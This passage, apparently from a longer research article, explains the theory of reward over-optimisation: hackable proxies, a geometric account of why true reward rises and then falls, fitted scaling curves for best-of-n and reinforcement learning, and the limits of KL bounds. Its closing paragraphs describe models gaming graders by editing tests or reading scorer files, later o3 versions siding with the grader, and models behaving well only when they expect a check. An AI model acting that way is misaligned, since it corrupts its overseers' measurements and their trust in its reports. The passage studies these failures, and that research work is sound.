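A proxy also counts as hackable if it undervalues some excellent behaviour that training would never discover. Skalse and colleagues' example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The reward that raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics scores and the one that ruined the legal model's answers were both hackable, so the theorem can't explain why the outcomes differed.

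### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid at first raises both. At a face, the policy can't continue in that direction and has to move along the surface, which may lower the true reward.

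A model with three possible outputs gives the simplest version. Here the solid is a flat triangle with one output at each corner.

| Output | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Showy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 |

The model starts with equal probabilities, which give an average proxy reward of 0.60 and an average true reward of 0.53. Following the steepest proxy gain shifts probability from the poor output to the other two. When the poor output reaches zero, the policy is 44% sound and 56% showy, the proxy is 0.91 and the true reward is 0.78. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace sound outputs with showy ones. The proxy then rises to 1.00 while the true reward falls to 0.60.

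This explains why, in several of the cases, early training removes outputs that are bad by any standard, while later training selects among outputs on which the proxy and the goal disagree. It also explains why some runs never decline, since both rewards can rise as training moves along the surface.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for declines in true reward in simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The worlds and the proxy errors were artificial, so this rate is not an estimate for language models. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work with hand-made proxies that found hacking in five of nine settings.

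The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the three-output example, the angle is about 34 degrees, so the threshold is about 56% of the steepest rate. Along the edge of the triangle, the proxy rises at only 19% of the steepest rate, so the rule stops training exactly where the true reward peaks.

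If training gains less and less proxy reward per unit of distance, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result over all true rewards within the angle. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if others would have kept rising, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. For large models, estimating how often a policy takes each action also takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

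### Curves fitted to over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and then falls as language models are optimised against a learned reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the true reward.

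Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, measured from a starting value of 0, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are numbers fitted to each reward model and method. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline can take a long time. If the peak came at 100 draws, the gain would disappear at about five million. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

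Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β and therefore later and higher peaks. Even large reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less, as a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

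Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence from that point, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. In those experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They attribute the loss already included in α mainly to regressional failure and the decline governed by β mainly to extremal failure. On this reading, collecting fresh human judgments during training repairs only the extremal failure. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each and the same α and β throughout, the final reward increases by βd log k, while the part due to α doesn't change. This result is calculated from the fitted curve, not measured in a separate experiment.

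All of this predates current models, and the artificial judge leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the general design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest dataset contained 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

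√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's outputs.

Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of true reward, with standard deviation σ. It gives an upper limit on the gain of

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

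where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the limit is close to what selection achieves. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats, so the limit is 2.69σ, and choosing directly by true value gains 2.51σ. The second part shows how slowly data helps. Even if every response is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%.

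Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Their limit becomes flat once the data run out, and it does not predict whether the true reward will then hold steady or fall.

### Distance and danger

Both sets of curves measure optimisation by KL divergence, which developers commonly restrict for safety. Wahi (September 2026) shows why neither the size of the error nor the distance from the starting model reliably indicates the danger.

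A constant error, like the marker's five extra points on every script, does no harm however large it is. Wahi illustrates the role of distance with three outputs that start with equal probabilities. All are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1, so the starting gap is 0.33. One policy moves most of its probability to the first output, which gives a KL divergence of 0.280 nats and reduces the gap to 0.15. Another raises the second output's probability from 33% to 40%, which gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but increases the gap to 0.40. The first policy moved about twenty times as far, but its gap is smaller because it moved probability away from the output that the proxy overrates.

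Distance does give a guarantee when the errors are bounded. If the difference between proxy and true reward always lies within a range of width W, the gap can't change by more than

W × √(K/2),

where K is again the KL divergence. Take a verifier that makes only false positives, so that W is 1. At 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by at most 0.10, which is a useful assurance. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 20 draws, the bound is 1, the largest gap possible, and it rules out nothing. Training that makes a rare behaviour common goes well beyond this. Concentrating all probability on the accepted answers in the 2.5% example takes 3.7 nats.

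The bound also applies only to the model's behaviour. Limiting how many words of a prompt may change doesn't limit the KL divergence, since one new sentence can alter every response. The contract reviewer's preamble was a small edit of this kind.

### What the theory does not predict

None of these results gives the turning point until someone has measured the true reward. The fitted curves require α and β, which Gao and colleagues estimated from the judge's scores at many distances. The stopping rule requires the angle between the proxy and a goal that nobody can write down. The data rule contains an unknown share p and holds only up to a constant factor. Verma therefore could not have calculated in advance when the search agent's accuracy would start to fall.

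Even the shape of the curve can vary. Wahi cites an analysis of selection at the time of use that allows for steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Which one occurs depends on where the errors lie among the outputs the model can produce. Those errors are an input to the theory, so it could not have predicted that a judge would favour certain stock terms or that an agent would find published bug fixes on the network. Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in reinforcement learning where true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would not have predicted the collapse.

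The calculations above treat the proxy's error as a fixed property of each output, so the optimiser only finds errors that already exist. A model that represents its grader can break this assumption. If it can edit the tests or read the scorer's files, it can create new errors. Gao and colleagues left this adversarial failure out of their curves because they considered the models of 2022 too weak for it, and warned that the curves may break down once models become capable of it.

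In the experiments with o3, later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that models have begun to move in that direction. Such a model might also behave well whenever it expects a check. The measured gap would then be small as long as the model could recognize the evaluators' tests, and a curve fitted to those measurements would not show how the model behaves when it expects no check.
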